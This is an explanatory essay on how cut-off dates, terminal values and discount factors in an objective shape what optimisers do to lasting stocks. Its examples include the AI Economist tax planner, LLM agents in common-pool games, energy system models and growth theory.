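# How the choice of time horizon shapes AI objectives for whole systems

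## How an objective for a whole system marks off a stretch of time

People often judge the condition of a whole system by a single number. Governments track national output or some measure of total welfare, fishery managers track the yearly catch, and ecologists have several competing measures of how ordered an ecosystem is. This kind of number, called an aggregate, sums up the system's condition at one moment. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state of the system, and an optimiser is any process, human or machine, that searches for the policy with the highest score.

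An aggregate gives one reading per year, or per step of a simulation. To score a policy, someone has to combine these readings into one total, which means deciding which years count and how much. The objective's time horizon is the stretch of time that the total covers. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also publishes "time horizons", but those measure how long a task a model can complete.) The choice of years and weights can determine whether a policy that empties a lake of fish in year eleven scores better or worse than one that leaves the fish alone.

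### The general objective

For that lake and the villages around it, the state in year t, written s_t, is everything about them that affects what happens next: the number of fish, the boats, the water quality, this year's catch. Stocks are the parts of the state that last from one year to the next and affect later results, most obviously the fish. A policy might be "catch a fifth of the fish each year". The state and the policy, together with chance, produce the next state. The aggregate W(s_t) could be the total income of the villages in year t.

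A general objective for such a system is

J = Σ w_t · W(s_t) + V(s_T), with the sum running from t = 1 to t = T.

J is the score of the policy. T is the cut-off date, the last period that counts. Each w_t is a time weight, which sets how much the reading in period t adds to the score. V is the terminal value, a credit for s_T, the state in which the policy leaves the system at the cut-off date.

The weights on different years affect the best action because stocks, such as fish populations, carry over from one year to the next. If nothing carried over, the best action in each year would be the same under any set of positive weights, and only the score would change. But fish caught this year cannot breed next year, so a larger catch now can reduce later catches, and the weights determine how much a gain in one year counts against a loss in another.

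Several familiar ways of handling time turn out to be choices of w_t:

| Way of handling time | Weights | What happens to distant periods |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 1 up to period T, 0 afterwards | Period T counts in full, period T + 1 not at all |
| Discount factor γ, between 0 and 1 | γ^t | Each period weighs γ times as much as the one before |
| Rolling window of k periods | 1 for the k periods next to the present, 0 for the rest | They enter or leave the total as the window moves |
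| Long-run average | 1/T for every period, with T growing without limit | Any finite stretch, even a century, ends up with no weight |

Practical objectives often combine a cut-off with a discount factor, and the one that bites first does most of the work.

Leaving V out of the formula is the same as setting V(s_T) to zero for every state. A lake full of fish and a dead lake then have the same value on the last day, which gives an optimiser an incentive to run down the stock as that day approaches. This is called an end effect. A well-chosen V can correct it, but choosing one is hard.

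### Leaving out years and leaving out people

Whoever builds an aggregate decides which people and places it covers. The income of the lake villages does not include the town downstream, so a policy is not penalized for sending dirty water there. A cut-off date at year T excludes the villagers of year T + 1 in the same way. The designers may not have judged either group unimportant, but the effect on the search is the same as if they had, because any gain inside the boundary outweighs any loss outside it. People beyond the cut-off date are less able to object to being excluded, since the town can complain, sue or send a delegation, while the villagers of year T + 1 may not have been born.

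It is easier to see which people an objective covers than how much time it covers, because the group is usually part of the measure's name, as in "national income". The length of time tends to be set by an episode length, a reporting period or a default software setting.

### A tax planner that learned over 1,000 steps

The time boundary in an objective can be easy to miss. In *The AI Economist*, a well-known early attempt to have a learning system optimize a social aggregate, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to set taxes in a small simulated economy. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Four simulated workers, who were learning at the same time, moved around a 25-by-25 grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. One run of the simulation, called an episode, lasted 1,000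 steps and contained ten tax periods of 100 steps. At the start of each period, the network set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the simulation divided the revenue equally among the workers.

The aggregate was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity was the total number of coins, and equality ran from 0, where one worker owned everything, to 1, where all workers owned the same amount. On this measure the learned planner scored 16% higher than the next best scheme, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a second version of the study, reported a gain of 12% in a four-worker economy, and 8% on a different welfare measure that favoured the poor.

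The planner's reward at each step was the change in welfare since the step before. Write W_t for welfare at step t and add the changes up:

(W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + … + (W_1000 − W_999) = W_1000 − W_0.

The intermediate welfare levels cancel, and because the objective also includes the starting level W_0, only W_1000 remains. Zheng and colleagues note that without discounting, the objective reduces to welfare at the end of the episode, though the 2021 version repeats the equation without this remark. In the notation above, w_t is zero for the first 999 steps and one for the last. Early earnings still matter because coins accumulate, but a long period of inequality in the middle of the episode would not lower the planner's objective if the final distribution were equal.

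Training did use discounting, with γ = 0.998, a value listed in an appendix table of training settings. Even this close to 1, the discount factor matters. If we take the equation at face value and collect the terms for each W_t, the final reading gets a weight of 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. The other 86.5% is spread over the previous readings, with more weight on the earlier ones. Discounting therefore turned a target for the last step into something closer to a running average.

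The 2020 paper has only one sentence on weights over time, but it covers weights between people in more detail. It sets out three ways of weighting one person's welfare against another's: equally, by counting only the poorest, or by giving more weight to those with less. Its ethics section also warns about communities that the data might leave out.

### What the episode leaves out

The score excludes everything that happens after step 1,000, and the objective has no terminal value. Wood and stone that workers still hold at the end add nothing to the score. A harvested cell has a 1% chance per step of growing back, so cells that workers strip during the last tax period will more often than not still be bare when the episode ends, but this doesn't lower the score. Houses are permanent and block other workers, yet a grid too full of houses for anyone to work in again would score as well as an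 open one with the same coins.

Other omissions come from the design of the economy. A worker's skill never changes within an episode, coins earn no return, and nobody is born or retires. Taxes in a real country act over decades through education and investment, and the simulation has neither. Zheng and colleagues mention education as a long-term effect that the classic one-period theory of taxation cannot handle. Their planner made progress by working over ten periods, but it still couldn't account for education because workers' skills were fixed.

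The cut-off probably did little harm to the comparison Zheng and colleagues wanted to make, because all the tax schemes faced the same 1,000 steps and few stocks in the simulated economy could carry damage forward. In a richer model with schools and savings but the same episode length, a planner could raise its score by underfunding both near the end. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. The limitations they list in the two versions of the paper include the small number of workers and the crude notion of skill, but not the length of the episode.

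Later work first increased the size of the population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a successor calibrated to US data, with ten thousand households.

### How the weights slip by

The same survey shows how easy it is to lose track of time weights. Rawat restates the planner's goal as a discounted sum of welfare levels, but the original is a discounted sum of changes in welfare. For simplicity, suppose welfare is the number of coins. In a sum of changes, a coin counts once, at the step when someone earns it, and with γ = 0.998 a coin from the first step is worth about seven times as much as a coin from the last. In a sum of levels, a coin counts again at every later step, and the ratio is about 3,200 to 1. The restatement does no harm as a summary of the method, but a planner that used it as an objective would favor early coins far more strongly.

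A horizon can also come from a software default. For a simulation of a large population of interacting agents, Rawat uses a public code library called MFAX and keeps its default horizon of 30 steps. Rawat also keeps the default strength of the terminal value, a penalty for ending far from the population average. The discount factor is 0.99, so the thirtieth step still has 74% of full weight and the thirty-first has none. Elsewhere in the survey, a standard business-cycle model runs for 200 periods with a discount factor of 0.96. The weight there falls to about 0.03% by the last period, so moving the cut-off would change almost nothing. A reader therefore needs both the episode length and the discount factor to judge what stretch of time an objective covers.

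A reporting period can affect behavior even where it isn't the cut-off. In the tax simulation, high-earning workers learned to bunch their income into some of the 100-step tax periods and earn little in others, because that lowered their total bill under schedules with low rates at the top. Dividing time into tax periods was enough to produce this behavior without anyone programming it.

### Ways of combining periods other than a plain sum

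The objective so far has been a sum over periods, but it doesn't have to be. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial for control engineers, who design automatic controllers for power grids, traffic and data networks. It covers how these controllers should share out scarce resources, and its open problems include a list of alternatives to summing over time.

A planner could judge a policy by its worst period. Or it could multiply the periods together, which Hall and colleagues suggest for cases where nobody can say how a unit of welfare in one period compares with a unit in another. Rescaling all the figures for one period changes every policy's product by the same factor, so the ranking survives. (The product does need a zero point. When the tutorial multiplies across people, it measures each person's gain from a worst-case benchmark.)

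Suppose policy A yields welfare of 9, 9 and 1 over three periods, and policy B yields 6, 6 and 6. A has the higher sum, 19 to 18. B does better when policies are ranked by their worst period, 6 to 1, or by the product of all three, 216 to 81, because both rules give more weight than the sum does to A's collapse in the third period. If only the first two periods are counted, A wins under all three rules, because even a worst-period rule doesn't count a collapse in a period that someone has chosen to leave out.

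The rolling window on the list is also a set of time weights, but it applies to the past. It is for controllers that record what each person has received and compensate those who have lost out. A society might want old entries in that record to expire, so that an allocation from ten years ago no longer affects today's.

It also matters whether the controller combines people first or periods first. In an example from the tutorial, two agents must complete a task in each of two periods, and the aim is to keep the largest individual burden low. If one agent does the task alone, it bears a burden of 10 and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears 8. If the controller takes the largest burden in each period and adds these up, splitting the task is better, with 8 + 8 = 16 against 10 + 10 = 20 for taking turns. If it first totals each agent's burden over both periods and then takes the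 largest total, taking turns is better, with 10 against 16. Both periods have equal weight in either case, and the only change is the stretch of time within which an agent's good and bad periods can offset each other. Similarly, in the tutorial's simulated week of bus services for a city and its suburb, requiring equal treatment every day left both zones with less over the week than the other rules did.

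Pooling over time has its own risk when the window keeps moving. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again. In the tutorial's simulation of a small power grid, a plan designed to protect the worst-off consumer gave one consumer no grid energy in the first steps and made up for it later. Hall and colleagues point out that if the controller carries out only the first step of each plan, that consumer may never get any energy.

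They are unusually explicit about their own time boundary. They write that the systems they have in mind change fast, so a perspective of many generations is "not adequate or necessary". That seems right for video streams and spare buses, but their examples of scarce resources also include water rights, and they name groundwater as something a controller might deplete. They would prevent this with a hard constraint, a limit that the controller may not cross whatever the score. An aquifer can take far longer to refill than a bus timetable takes to change, and whoever sets the limit still has to decide how many years of water it should protect.

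## What an optimiser does as the cut-off date approaches

An optimiser values a fish in the lake only for the later catches it makes possible. As the cut-off date approaches, fewer of those catches count towards the score, and after the last harvest none do. Economists and engineers work out the best policy in such cases by backward induction, solving the last period first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start.

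Write R_t(s) for the best score still obtainable from period t onwards when the system is in state s. Then

R_t(s) = max [ w_t · W + R_{t+1}(s′) ].

The maximum is over the actions available in period t, W is the reading an action produces in that period, and s′ is the state the action leads to in the next period. The calculation starts just after the cut-off date, when R_{T+1} equals the terminal value V, or zero if the objective has none.

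With no terminal value, the second term disappears in period T. Only the current reading remains, so the best action is to catch every fish within reach. In period T−1, a fish left in the water is worth what it and its offspring will add to the final catch, and in period T−2 it is worth what they will add to the last two catches. A fish's value to the optimiser therefore depends on how many counted periods remain.

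### Twenty rounds at a common pool

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models share a resource, using several games, one of which is simple enough to solve by hand. A group of n agents shares a pool that holds at most 4n units and starts full. In each of 20 rounds, every agent chooses between restrained and intensive extraction. With S units in the pool, an agent gets S/(2n) from restrained extraction and twice as much from intensive extraction, so the payoffs are 2 and 4 when the pool is full.

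After each harvest, the remaining units regrow. If L units remain, the next round starts with L + 2L(1 − L/4n) units, up to the cap of 4n. A full pool refills when everyone holds back, because they harvest half of it and the other half doubles. If everyone extracts intensively, nothing is left to regrow, and the pool stays empty in every later round.

A single planner choosing for the whole group can work backwards from the last round. In round 20, stripping the pool gives each agent 4 and restraint gives 2. The stock that restraint would save no longer counts, so stripping is best. In round 19, stripping again gives each agent 2 more than restraint, but it forfeits the 4 that each could take in round 20, so restraint is best. In round 18, stripping would forfeit 6. A full pool with m rounds left to play is worth 2m + 2 per agent.

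The stock that restraint preserves is therefore worth 40 units of catch per agent in round 1, 38 in round 2, 4 in round 19 and nothing in round 20. Preserving it always means giving up 2 units of catch. The falling value doesn't show in the harvest, because the best action stays the same for 19 rounds and changes only in round 20, when the value drops below 2.

Having only some agents hold back cannot improve on this plan. The total catch plus whatever remains in the pool must equal the starting stock plus the regrowth. The starting stock is 4 per agent, and regrowth can add at most 2 per agent after each of the first 19 harvests, so the catch and leftovers together cannot exceed 4 + 38 = 42 per agent. If all agents hold back in every round, they catch 40 each and leave 2 per agent in the water, whereas if they hold back for 19 rounds and then strip the pool, they catch all 42.

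Willis and colleagues measure welfare as the total catch, rescaled so that the worst possible play scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst play is to strip the pool immediately, which yields 4 per agent. The best play yields 42 per agent and permanent restraint yields 40, so permanent restraint scores (40 − 4)/(42 − 4), or about 0.95.

| What the group does | Catch per agent | Score | Pool at the start of a 21st round |
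|---|---|---|---|
| Strips the pool in round 1 | 4 | 0 | Empty |
| Holds back for 18 rounds, strips in round 19 | 40 | 0.95 | Empty |
| Holds back in all 20 rounds | 40 | 0.95 | Full |
| Holds back for 19 rounds, then nine agents in ten extract intensively | 41.8 | 0.995 | 14.5% full |
| Holds back for 19 rounds, strips in round 20 | 42 | 1 | Empty |

The best and the worst play both end with an empty pool. A group that kept the pool full and one that destroyed it a round early can both score 0.95. In the fourth row, one agent in ten holds back in the last round, which is enough to save the resource. If everyone then showed restraint, the pool would be back above 90% of capacity after eight more rounds. Holding back lowers the group's score by about half a percentage point, so an optimiser maximising this score would strip the pool completely.

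The penalty for sustainable use shrinks as the game gets longer. By the same arithmetic, permanent restraint would score 0.75 in a game of five rounds and 0.99 in a game of 100.

Stripping the pool in round 20 serves the group's own objective, so it isn't a failure of cooperation. A single planner in charge of every agent would do the same, and better coordination would only make the outcome more reliable. Willis and colleagues did find failures of cooperation when they had three language models write strategies for the game, then simulated users who tended to copy whichever model and instructions had earned more. The population ended up with an average score of 0.15 in groups of 64 and 0.91 in groups of four. Low scores like the first come from individuals taking more than is good for the group. The usual remedies, such as reputation or better communication, might raise those scores, but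 they wouldn't stop the group from stripping the pool in round 20.

### A planned ending that looks like a collapse

Language-model agents seem to have done this in GovSim, a similar game in which they share a fishery, a pasture or a river. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran it with five agents and no communication. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately names a number of units to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to the cap. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. The group can take 50 units per round (10 per agent) indefinitely, but in the last round it does best to take all 100.

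A game normally lasts 12 rounds, but Yuan and colleagues also ran games of 120 rounds. They were testing Theory of Scene, a prompting method that has each agent work out from the shared situation how the team should divide the work. In the fishery version, agents using this method sustained their harvest throughout the game and emptied the pool in the final rounds. Under two rival methods, CFD and HypMinds, the pool ran out earlier. Yuan and colleagues plotted the share of runs in which the pool survived to each round, and the curve falls for all three methods. They interpret the fall as a planned end game under their own method and as a collapse under the other two.

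The timing supports this reading, and so does the pool still being at capacity when the end game began. Moving the announced end date would be a stronger test, since a planned ending should move with it. The extra catch of 50 can't have been much of a temptation. Stripping the pool at the end raises the group's total from 6,000 to 6,050 over 120 rounds, a gain of less than 1%, and from 600 to 650 over 12 rounds, a gain of about 8%.

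In the standard 12-round game, the survival measure would not detect a group emptying the pool in the last round, because it counts the round in which the pool is emptied as survived. Agents using ProAgent, another rival method, emptied the pool in the first round of every run of the river version, taking exactly 100 units, and had a survival rate of 8.3%, or one round out of 12. A group that emptied the pool in round 12 would therefore have a survival rate of 100%.

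The pasture and river versions went worse for Theory of Scene. Half of its long runs had ended by round 12 in the pasture and by round 28 on the river, far too early for an end game. The agents divided the sustainable half of the pool among themselves in ordinary rounds, then divided the whole pool in a single round. Taking 20 units each is the best possible action in round 120, but in round 12 it ends the game and loses the remaining 108 rounds of harvest. An observer has to know the cut-off date as well as the action to tell these two cases apart.

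### Storage that empties in June

Energy planners see the same effect in their models. Schmidt (2025) modelled fully renewable energy systems for Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*. These systems can store hydrogen in salt caverns and burn it to generate electricity when there is too little wind or sun. The model runs from July to June in 12 monthly stages. In each stage, the planner minimises the cost of the current month plus the expected cost of all later months.

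To find a good policy, the algorithm repeatedly works backwards through the months, using backward induction with the weather added. It estimates how much a unit of stored hydrogen would save in the following month and passes that figure back to the month before. A low store is riskier in November than in March because the dark, windless weeks are still ahead, so hydrogen loses value towards spring for a physical reason.

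The end of the model year adds a second, artificial loss of value. The model has no months after June, so hydrogen left in the cavern on the last day saves no later costs. Schmidt notes that without a further condition the planner would empty the storage "greedily". The modelled year is supposed to represent many similar years, so another winter should follow. Schmidt prevents the emptying by setting a target for the final storage level, but warns that this is only a coarse stand-in for the value of stored energy after June and may still bias the results.

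### Power plants near the end of a plan

In plans that cover several decades, the end effect changes what the planner builds. Suppose a wind farm costs 1,000 to build and 10 a year to run, while a gas plant with the same output costs 300 to build and 60 a year to run. Over 25 years the wind farm is cheaper, at 1,250 against 1,800. If only ten of those years fall before the cut-off date, the gas plant is cheaper, at 900 against 1,100. The two cost the same over 14 years. A least-cost plan that ends in 2050 would therefore switch to gas in about 2037, even if technology, prices and demand stayed the same.

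In this case, the plan stops renewing a long-lived stock rather than stripping it, because most of the benefit of renewal would arrive after the cut-off. The effect also starts much earlier than in the common-pool game, where one round of intensive extraction is enough to use up the pool. How early an end effect begins depends on how long the stock takes to pay back its cost or, if the optimiser is running the stock down, on how quickly it can deplete it.

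*Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews how models of national and international energy systems handle this problem. It explains that end effects favour options that are cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, and quick fixes such as fitting carbon capture to existing plants. This puts solar, wind and especially long-lived hydropower at a disadvantage.

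Their review covers 330 publications, 308 of them single-model studies. Only 181 of those gave enough detail about their set-up for a full analysis, and 15 of the 181, about 8%, reported running the model past the year of interest to keep end effects away from it. Some others may have done so without reporting it. Many rely on modelling software that adjusts investment costs near the end of the model run, for example by crediting a plant with a salvage value for its unused years. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues conclude from the few studies on the question that such adjustments reduce end effects but don't remove them.

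### The turnpike theorem

The restraint in the first 19 rounds of the common-pool game follows a general pattern that economists first studied in models of growth. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model*, an online lecture with code, works through a standard example in which a planner divides each period's output between consumption and capital. Capital raises later output but wears out at 2% per period, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the plan had no end, the best policy would bring capital to about 9.58 units and hold it there, investing just enough to replace what wears out.

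With a last period T, an optimal plan must also satisfy the condition that leftover capital multiplied by its marginal value equals zero. In this model, one more unit of consumption is always worth something, and the planner could always consume leftover capital. Its marginal value is therefore positive, so the amount left over must be zero.

The lecture computes the best plan for horizons from 25 to 250 periods, with capital starting at a third of its steady level. In the long plans, capital climbs to the steady level, stays close to it most of the time and falls to zero at the end. The longer the plan, the longer capital stays near that level.

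Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named this the turnpike property in 1958, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long drive, it is quicker to detour to the motorway, stay on it for most of the trip and leave it near your destination. HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, a page on the history of economic thought, adds the case of a planner who must leave some minimum amount of capital. In its example, capital rises to exactly the minimum at the end, because leaving any more would mean giving up consumption for no benefit. The more time the planner has, the closer the best path stays to that of a plan with no end date.

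Grüne, Kellett and Weller (2017), in *On the relation between turnpike properties for finite and infinite horizon optimal control problems*, define the turnpike property precisely. Their definition takes as given a range of starting states, a distance that counts as "near" the steady state, and a margin by which a plan may fall short of the best score. The system has the property if every plan within that margin spends at most C periods away from the steady state, where C is the same number for every horizon. If C is 30, a 50-period plan could spend up to 60% of its periods away from the steady state, but a 1,000-period plan could spend at most 3%.

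Not every system has this property. Grüne and colleagues prove that, when two conditions hold, a system has it over finite horizons exactly when it has it over an infinite one. They state the conditions in terms of costs, which an optimiser minimises, and count each period's cost relative to the steady state:

- The lowest achievable total cost must stay within fixed bounds however long the plan is. This usually requires that the system can get to the steady state quickly enough from wherever it starts.
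- A plan with a limited total cost must keep the system itself within limits, so that no stock grows without bound.

Both depend on a condition that control theorists call strict dissipativity. Every period away from the steady state must incur a loss, even after counting the change in the stock. The common-pool game meets this condition. If a unit in the pool is valued the same as a unit of catch, the net result of each round is the regrowth. Regrowth is highest, at 2 per agent, when half the capacity remains after the harvest. A round that leaves any other amount yields less, and no later round can make up the difference. Stripping the pool in round 20 raises the actual score only because that score gives the remaining stock no value.

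Discounting weakens the guarantee. A large departure late in a plan barely changes a discounted total, so a plan can score almost as well as the best one and still abandon the steady state well before the end. For discounted problems, Grüne and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to an initial stretch of the plan, and a longer stretch may require a plan to score closer to the best. They report that all the sufficient conditions they know of for these problems work only when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The weaker guarantee matters for learning systems, which usually find good policies rather than the best one.

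### Whether end effects are harmless because they come late

The turnpike theorem suggests a defence of finite horizons. If the cut-off date distorts only the last stretch of a long plan, people can act on the early part and ignore the rest.

The defence works when someone actually discards the end of the plan. Controllers that replan after every step, moving the cut-off forward each time, never reach the end of any plan, so the cut-off matters only if it affects the first step. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues describe the decision horizon, a term from operations research for the shortest look-ahead that leaves the first decision free of end effects. In the common-pool game it is two rounds, so a group that looked two rounds ahead, acted on the first and then planned again would never strip the pool.

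A plan with a fixed end date fails when people or machines carry it out to the last step. Suppose a group plays 20 rounds of the common-pool game to the best possible score, and its successors then start a 20-round plan of their own. The first group takes 42 per agent, a perfect score of 1, and leaves the second an empty pool. The total over 40 rounds is therefore 42 per agent, whereas permanent restraint would have brought 80. By stripping the pool, the first group gained 2 per agent, while its successors lost 40.

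The size of that loss comes from the rule that an empty pool never regrows. In the growth model, successors who inherited a little capital could build it up again after some lean years. With a collapsed fishery or an extinct species, they have nothing to rebuild from. Delaying the loss until the last counted period doesn't help, because an irreversible loss affects every period after it.

A short plan may also have no undistorted part to rely on. The theorem limits how many periods a plan can spend away from the steady state, so it guarantees nothing for a plan no longer than that limit. Energy plans come close to this. In the wind farm and gas plant example, the last 14 years were distorted, more than half of a plan that runs from 2025 to 2050.

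The results that readers care about most may also be the closest to the cut-off date. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues found that studies strongly tend to end in years that feature in climate policy, above all 2050. Governments often want to know the mix of power plants in 2050, and in a study that ends that year, this is the result most exposed to end effects.

As a fixed end date approaches, the distorted years make up a larger share of each new plan. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues estimate that the typical horizon has been shrinking by about 1.1 years for every year of publication, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Using the wind and gas figures above, a plan made in 2010 with a 2050 cut-off had 26 years before the switch to gas. A plan made in 2025 has 11, and one made in 2037 would start with the gas plant.

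## How a discount rate thins out the future

Exponential discounting weights a period t steps away by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Economists usually quote a discount rate d instead, with γ = 1/(1 + d), so a rate of 5% a year gives a γ of about 0.952.

Small differences in the discount rate compound into large differences in the present value of a future cost. In an example from Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, a €1,000 cost due in 2050 counts as €671 in 2010 terms at a rate of 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%. Energy models commonly use rates between 2% and 10%, though some modellers choose not to discount at all. Higher rates often delay the adoption of low-carbon technology in these models.

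The weights of all periods from the present onwards add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total is called the effective horizon, because an undiscounted objective would need to run for that many periods to have the same total weight. It is 101 years at a discount rate of 1%, 21 years at 5% and 11 years at 10%. Periods beyond the effective horizon still count, unlike those beyond a cut-off. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 periods, and the periods from the twentieth step onwards hold 36% of the total weight.

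Reinforcement learning mostly treats the discount factor γ as a setting chosen for computational convenience, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe in *Why wait?*, which compares how biology, economics and machine learning treat waiting. The choice of γ still determines the effective horizon.

### When the rate falls with distance

Under exponential discounting, each extra year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Under hyperbolic discounting, that percentage shrinks as the delay grows. In a common hyperbolic formula, the present value of a reward x after a delay D is x/(1 + kD), where a larger k means more impatience.

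People who discount this way change their plans. The psychologist George Ainslie, quoted in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), reported in 1991 that most adults would rather have $50 at once than $100 in two years, but that almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. With k = 1 per year, the formula reproduces both preferences. The $100 in two years is worth about $33 today, less than the immediate $50. When both payments are four years further away, the $50 is worth $10 and the $100 about $14. Someone who chooses the $100 in advance will want to switch when the $50 becomes available. An exponential discounter never switches, because a two-year wait multiplies value by γ² whether it starts today or in four years.

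A simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, applies one extra reduction to everything that isn't immediate, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. A fishery planner who discounts this way can sincerely plan to fish hard this year and conserve from next year on. But when next year arrives, the extra reduction no longer applies to that year's catch, so the planner chooses to fish hard again.

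A falling discount rate need not make someone abandon an earlier plan if it comes from uncertainty about a hazard. Suppose the yearly chance of losing a reward is either 1% or 20%, and both are equally likely. The average chance of still having the reward drops by 10.5% in the first year but by only 1.3% in the twenty-first, because a reward that has lasted 20 years probably faces the lower hazard. Someone who reaches year 20 with the reward intact will have learned the same thing, so they will stick to the plan.

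### The common pool without a last round

In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, a group that holds back harvests half the stock, and a group that extracts intensively takes all of it. If the game runs forever with a discount factor γ and all agents must act alike, permanent restraint yields 1/2 of the pool's capacity in every round, for a discounted total of 1/(2(1 − γ)). Stripping the pool at once yields 1 and then nothing. Stripping is therefore better when γ is below 1/2, an effective horizon of less than two rounds.

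A planner has finer control if it can tell some agents to harvest intensively while the rest hold back. If one agent in a hundred switches to intensive harvesting when the pool is full, the catch rises by 0.5% of capacity. The next round then starts with 0.5% less stock, which lowers the catch by 0.25% of capacity. Since the pool recovers half of the shortfall each round, the later losses are 0.125%, 0.0625% and so on. Without discounting, the losses add up to 0.5%, cancelling the gain. In general, with a discount factor of γ, a small increase in the intensive fraction gains 1/2 per unit now and loses γ/(4 − 2γ) per unit later. The loss is about 0.41 at γ = 0.9 and less than 1/2 for any γ below 1, so some depletion always increases the discounted total catch.

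The best level of depletion follows from the regrowth rule. If the group leaves a share L of capacity in the water, the next round starts with 3L − 2L². A small increase in L therefore adds 3 − 4L times as much to the next round's starting stock, and the planner should stop increasing L when γ(3 − 4L) = 1. This gives L = 3/4 − 1/(4γ), with the following results.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, in rounds | Stock at the start of each later round, as a share of capacity |
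|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 97.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 34.4% |
| 1/3 or less | 1.5 or less | 0 |

Discounting lowers the pool's stock from the first round and holds it at the lower level, whereas a cut-off left the pool full until the last round. Because this pool regrows so fast, the loss stays small until the effective horizon is only a few rounds long.

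The outcome also depends on which actions the planner can take. At γ = 0.4, a planner who can mix the two kinds of harvest keeps the pool about a third full, while one who must give every agent the same order destroys it.

### Stocks that grow more slowly than the discount rate

A nearly empty pool in this game triples every round, a growth rate of 200%. Extinction therefore becomes the best plan only when the discount factor is as low as 1/3, which is a discount rate of 200% per round. Most wild populations grow far more slowly.

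The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner with no rivals can maximise discounted profit by hunting a slow-growing species to extinction. The discount rate has to be high enough relative to the species' maximum growth rate, and the last animals must still sell for more than they cost to catch. Economists had previously blamed overfishing mostly on competition between fleets.

If a whale population can grow by at most 3% a year and its owner discounts at 5%, whales worth €1,000 today will be worth €1,030 next year, which counts as €981 now. Waiting therefore loses money every year, however few whales remain. Tannira and Bettencourt state the general rule, which is to wait while a reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect it when the two rates become equal. By that rule, a planner who applied the 2% to 10% rates usual in energy planning to slow-growing stocks, and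 valued them only for their yield, would harvest many of them to exhaustion.

Conversely, under the same rule, a loss is worth postponing for as long as it grows more slowly than the discount rate. A clean-up that costs €1,000 today and 3% more each year will cost about €19,200 in a century, but at a discount rate of 5% this counts as only €146 today. By this calculation, putting it off again looks better every year. Tannira and Bettencourt call such repeated delay seemingly rational but ruinous, and compare it to runaway debt.

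### Three reasons to discount

People who use the same discount rate may have quite different reasons for it. A formula known as the Ramsey rule separates them:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate for future consumption, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The number η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra euro falls as people get richer. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which wellbeing itself loses weight because it comes later. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, explain that the rule follows from a 1928 paper on saving by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, though he did not state it there.

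The growth term treats everyone's wellbeing equally. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times richer. With η = 1, an extra euro will do them a seventh as much good, and that alone justifies a discount rate of 2%.

δ usually includes the chance that the future never comes. In his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to cover only a background risk of human extinction. That gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 years. Even 0.1% a year is a considerable risk. Beard and Kaczmarek cite an estimate that, at that rate, people today would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

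An objective whose aggregate is in euros should use all the terms of the discount rate r. If the aggregate is already wellbeing, the objective should use only δ, because the wellbeing formula should itself reflect the falling value of money, and discounting by r would count growth twice.

The growth rate also depends on the policy. A planner who assumes 2% growth and then picks a policy that ruins the fishery discounts the losses of the people it impoverishes as if they were going to be rich. If consumption shrinks by 2% a year and η is 1, the growth term is −2%, and later consumption should count for more than present consumption.

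The only risk that Beard and Kaczmarek accept as a reason to discount future wellbeing is background risk, meaning risk that the choice at hand doesn't affect. If an action makes extinction more likely, the assessment has to count all the wellbeing that would be lost as a harm of that action. Using the added risk as a reason to discount that wellbeing would make the most dangerous policies look less harmful.

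Economists also disagree about η. William Nordhaus treated it as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations and favoured a fairly high value, which justifies heavily discounting the gains of a richer future. Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that such values imply strong conclusions about inequality today. With η = 3, an extra euro does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as it does for the rich person. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then be worthwhile even if over 99% of it were lost, and Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus favoured redistribution on that scale.

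### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought δ should ideally be zero. He called a preference for earlier wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He was repeating the view of the economist Arthur Pigou, who blamed a defect in how people see the future and wanted the state to protect later generations from it.

Much of the case against discounting wellbeing rests on the effect of compounding. At δ = 5%, one person's wellbeing today counts as much as that of 131 people in a century. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a 1992 essay that the usual reasons for discounting don't support this. Later benefits may be less certain, or their recipients richer, but uncertainty and wealth only roughly increase with time, so a planner should account for them directly. Parfit had objected in 1984 that some people in a richer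 future will still be poor, and that a discount based on average growth wrongs them.

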